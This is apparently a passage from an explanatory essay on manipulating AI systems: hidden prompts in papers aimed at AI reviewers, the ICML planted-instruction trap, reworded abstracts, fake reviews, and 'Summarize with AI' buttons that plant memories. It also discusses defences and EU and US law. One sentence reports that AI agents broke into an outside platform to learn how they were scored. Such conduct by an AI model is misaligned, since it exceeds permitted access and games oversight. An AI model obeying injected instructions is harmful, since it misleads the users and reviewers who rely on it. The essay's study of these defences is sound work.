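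In an experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, hidden instructions had no effect when the person using the chatbot explicitly asked for criticism. At the time, Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that a paper with a hidden prompt had appeared in a biomechanics journal. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

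One author defended the practice as a test of reviewers who misuse AI. Lin replies that a genuine trap wouldn't benefit the person who sets it. For example, an author could tell the chatbot to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without raising the score.

In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, set a trap for reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told any chatbot to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. The trap caught 506 reviewers. Many of them were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

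Hidden text shows an intent to conceal, but authors can also manipulate AI reviewers without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) raised the scores AI reviewers gave by rewording the abstract (the summary at the start of a paper). This took about five minutes and cost $1. The most effective version succeeded with about 38 percent of papers, and with more than half of those the AI reviewer had first recommended rejecting. One model's ratings rose by 1.31 points on a 10-point scale.

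Gal notes that such changes are hard to tell from ordinary editing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a higher score doesn't distinguish the two. If the score changes while the science stays the same, the reviewer is sensitive to wording, but the new wording could be manipulative or just clearer.

### Reviews for sale

Fake product reviews combine a commercial aim with data poisoning. A shop that ranks products by their average rating is using a simple predictor of quality. If a product has 20 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars, buying ten five-star reviews raises the average to 4. Sellers can also recruit real customers and refund the price after a good review, so both the account and the purchase are genuine. A seller can also buy one-star reviews for a competitor's product.

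The four questions give these answers:

| Who acts | What they want | What they change | At which stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a "Summarize" button | More recommendations | A user's saved memories | Deployment, including later conversations |
| Journalist with an invented page | To expose a weakness | What a chatbot finds on the web | Deployment |
| Author of a paper | A good review | What the reviewer's chatbot reads | Deployment |
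| Conference organiser | To catch reviewers who break their word | What the reviewer's chatbot reads | Deployment |
| Seller who buys reviews | More sales, or harm to a competitor | Ratings | Data collection |

The third and fourth rows differ only in who acts and what they want.

### What the records show

An operator can usually see what text or rating arrived, which account or website it came from, and when. It has to infer the motive, and even inferring the method can be difficult.

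Suppose a shop sells 10,000 products, 2 percent of which have bought reviews. A sudden burst of praise appears for 60 percent of these products and for 3 percent of the others, perhaps because a television programme mentioned them. The shop then sees 120 bought bursts and 294 honest ones, so a burst alone is weak evidence of bought reviews. Now suppose that half of the bought bursts, but only 5 percent of the honest ones, come mainly from new accounts. If the shop flags only these, it will flag 60 bought bursts and about 15 honest ones, and be right about four times out of five.

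Even then the shop knows only that someone probably bought the reviews. A competitor may have bought obviously fake praise to get the seller banned. The more reliably a shop punishes sellers for fake reviews, the more attractive this trick becomes. AI agents' motives can be just as hard to determine. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (METR, August 2026) reports that a group of agents broke into an outside platform in July 2026, apparently to learn how they were scored.

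One way to infer people's motives is to compare what they did with what they would have done if their explanation were true, as Lin does with the supposed traps. Another is to look at how they react to being caught. Techdirt's *prompt injection* page describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI in court filings and hid more after the first were discovered. A company's claim that it installed the software without reading the request would be easier to believe if the company removed its button after a warning.

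Similar wording is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. The hidden prompts in the papers Lin examined were often nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Lin therefore calls the prompts a questionable research practice, a category for conduct less serious than fraud. This allows Lin to condemn the act without claiming to know what each author intended.

### Defences that don't depend on the motive

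Some defences work without identifying who hid the text. A journal can find hidden text by comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software reads from a picture of the page, as Lin recommends. It could also give an AI reviewer only the text from the picture. This removes white text, whether a cheat or a conference organiser put it there, but it also removes image descriptions for blind readers, which are invisible on the page too.

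An assistant's developer can require users to confirm each new memory, and can block memories that mark a company as trusted. Users would lose a little convenience, and some would confirm without reading. Microsoft reports that its Copilot assistant filters known injection patterns, separates outside content from users' instructions, and lets users inspect and delete memories. Microsoft also advises organisations to search their email for links that open an assistant with a request containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

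An assistant can guard against invented pages by looking for a second, independent source and telling the user if there is only one. This check would have exposed the hot-dog championship, but it would also cast doubt on some true stories, since local news often has a single source at first. A determined liar could also get around the check by setting up several websites.

These measures can't stop Gal's reworded abstracts, which contain nothing to remove. A conference could have its AI reviewer read several paraphrases of each abstract and average the scores, much as randomised smoothing averages over noisy copies of an image. An author's choice of words would then affect the score less, but so would the clarity of the writing. The AI reviewer might also share a preference with the model that wrote the paraphrases.

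### Decisions that do

Motive matters more when an operator decides how to treat the people involved. Banning suits those who would otherwise come back with another method, such as people running fake accounts for distillation or the self-declared saboteurs behind Poison Fountain. It is too harsh for a bakery that added a button to its recipe page without knowing what it did.

An operator can instead change the price of manipulation, which works on people who want money and have something to lose. Suppose a planted memory is worth $1,000 to a company, and the assistant's operator has a 10 percent chance of discovering it. If it does, the company loses the benefit and also pays a penalty L, perhaps because the assistant stops citing its website. Planting the memory is the company's best response as long as

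0.9 × 1,000 > 0.1 × L

so the penalty has to exceed $9,000 to deter it. If the operator discovers half of all planted memories, anything above $1,000 is enough. No such penalty would deter someone who cares only about doing damage, and it might not have stopped the journalist either.

If many otherwise honest people manipulate a predictor in the same way, the operator should probably redesign it. Hidden prompts are useful to authors because reviewers secretly let chatbots form their opinions. AAAI, another AI conference, gave every paper submitted to its 2026 meeting an official AI review alongside the human ones. According to Lin, the AI reviews contain no scores, and people make the final decision. Authors can still try to influence these reviews, but they have less to gain.

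Some manipulators also have a complaint worth considering. The ICML results show that authors were right to suspect some reviewers of breaking the rules, though this didn't entitle them to a better score. The organisers acted on the problem directly and didn't need to judge the reviewers' intentions, because the reviewers had agreed to a clear rule and broken it. Guidelines in South Korea now ban hidden prompts in papers, according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), which should make enforcement easier there too. Laws on AI and computer misuse also rely on rules about conduct, but several still depend on intent.

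### Attacks, accidents and feedback loops in EU law

The EU's AI Act treats attacks separately from accidents. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or decide on university admissions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and tampering with pre-trained components.

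A separate paragraph of Article 15 requires the systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. It also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret this as a division between intentional and unintentional causes. They also observe that the wording sets a slightly higher standard for accidents than for attacks, perhaps because developers have more control over accidents. If a lender's model gets worse, the standard that applies may depend on whether someone meant to cause the problem. The lender often can't tell this from its data, so the safest course is to meet the higher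 standard in both cases.

Gaming doesn't fit this division well. An applicant who opens a credit line to raise a score acts deliberately, but submits the file with the lender's permission, so is hardly an unauthorised third party. Such cases may fall under the duty to cope with inconsistencies that arise from interaction with people, or under the general requirement of appropriate accuracy.

Steering is also hard to classify. Nolte and colleagues argue that the accuracy requirement can cover feedback loops even in systems that don't keep learning after release. But steering tends to raise accuracy, so an accuracy test won't reveal it.

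Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives the previous date for credit assessment as 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 and only retrains it on new data might argue that its design has not changed.

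### Manipulative systems and very large platforms

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because a distorting effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the operator intended it.

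The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most of the steering described earlier, such as a feed that makes people watch a few more minutes of video or shifts their political opinions slightly over seven weeks. Article 5 also seems a poor fit for the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because it applies to those who supply or use a manipulative AI system, whereas the button's owner influences an assistant that someone else supplies and the visitor uses.

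The EU's Digital Services Act can cover smaller effects because it focuses on risks to society. It applies to online services generally, but platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have additional duties once the European Commission designates them. Every year, they must assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among other things. The assessment must cover the design of their recommendation algorithms as well as deliberate manipulation by others, for example through fake accounts, so a platform can't avoid the duty by arguing that users, not its algorithm, caused the problem.

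These platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. But the act leaves them considerable freedom in how they reduce a risk. The additional duties don't apply to lenders, employers or small platforms, and they apply to an AI assistant only if the Commission designates it.

### Open gates and fake reviews in US law

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and decided that people who are allowed to look up a record don't violate this part of the law by doing so for an improper purpose.

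In most of the cases above, access was authorized. Loan applicants may submit files, authors may upload papers, and the journalist wrote on a personal website. Lying on a loan application isn't computer intrusion, though it can be a crime under other laws.

The act also punishes anyone who knowingly sends information or a command to a computer and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, so a prosecutor might argue that an unwanted entry in an assistant's memory qualifies. But the user clicked on the link, and the assistant's developer allows links to fill in requests. The company wanted a recommendation, so proving that it intended to cause damage would be difficult.

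The rules on fake reviews are clearer. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, for example by offering a refund in return for five stars. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation if the business knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. A shop that only hosts other people's reviews is generally not liable for them.

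The rule also prohibits a business from presenting a website it controls as a source of independent reviews of its own products. If a sausage maker had published a supposedly independent ranking with its own hot dogs in first place, it might have broken the rule, whether or not a chatbot repeated the claim.

| Rule | Who has to obey it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
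| AI Act, Article 5 | Suppliers and users of manipulative systems | Applies since February 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, additional duties | Designated platforms and search engines | Applies, since 2023 for the first ones designated |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone who accesses or damages a computer without authorisation | In force |
| FTC rule on reviews | Businesses that create, buy or sell fake reviews | In force since October 2024 |

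### Conduct between the rules

These laws bind different people, so an operator may have a duty to resist legal conduct. Once Article 15 applies, a lender will have to prepare its model for misleading data, but that doesn't mean everyone who supplies such data breaks the law.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons are the case least clearly covered by law. A general-purpose assistant is not normally a high-risk system, the button doesn't break into anything, and a request to remember a company isn't a customer review. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattacks, but a planted memory doesn't change the model itself. Consumer law may be the best remedy, since companies offer the button as a way to get a summary and conceal what else it does. The FTC could try to treat this as a deceptive practice under its general powers,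 and European authorities have similar rules against misleading consumers. Until regulators act, users depend mostly on the developers of their assistants for protection.

Rewording an abstract to get a better score from an AI reviewer is legal and probably should be, because any law against it would also threaten ordinary editing. Journals can deal with it by changing how they use AI. Institutions can likewise change how they assess applicants who open a credit line or retake a test.

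Collective action is harder to classify. If the freelancers who plant a dash in their résumés have the skill they claim, they have submitted true information through accounts they are allowed to use. Yet they intend to change the model's outputs, as a poisoner does. AI systems for hiring count as high-risk under the AI Act, so from December 2027 a developer may have to decide whether these freelancers are "unauthorised third parties". Deciding that they are would give it a legal reason to filter out their data. A developer that wanted to avoid their complaint could forbid coordinated changes in its terms of service and then call the freelancers unauthorised. Regulators could prevent this by clarifying that accurate data from genuine users is not an attack, even when the users coordinate how they present it.
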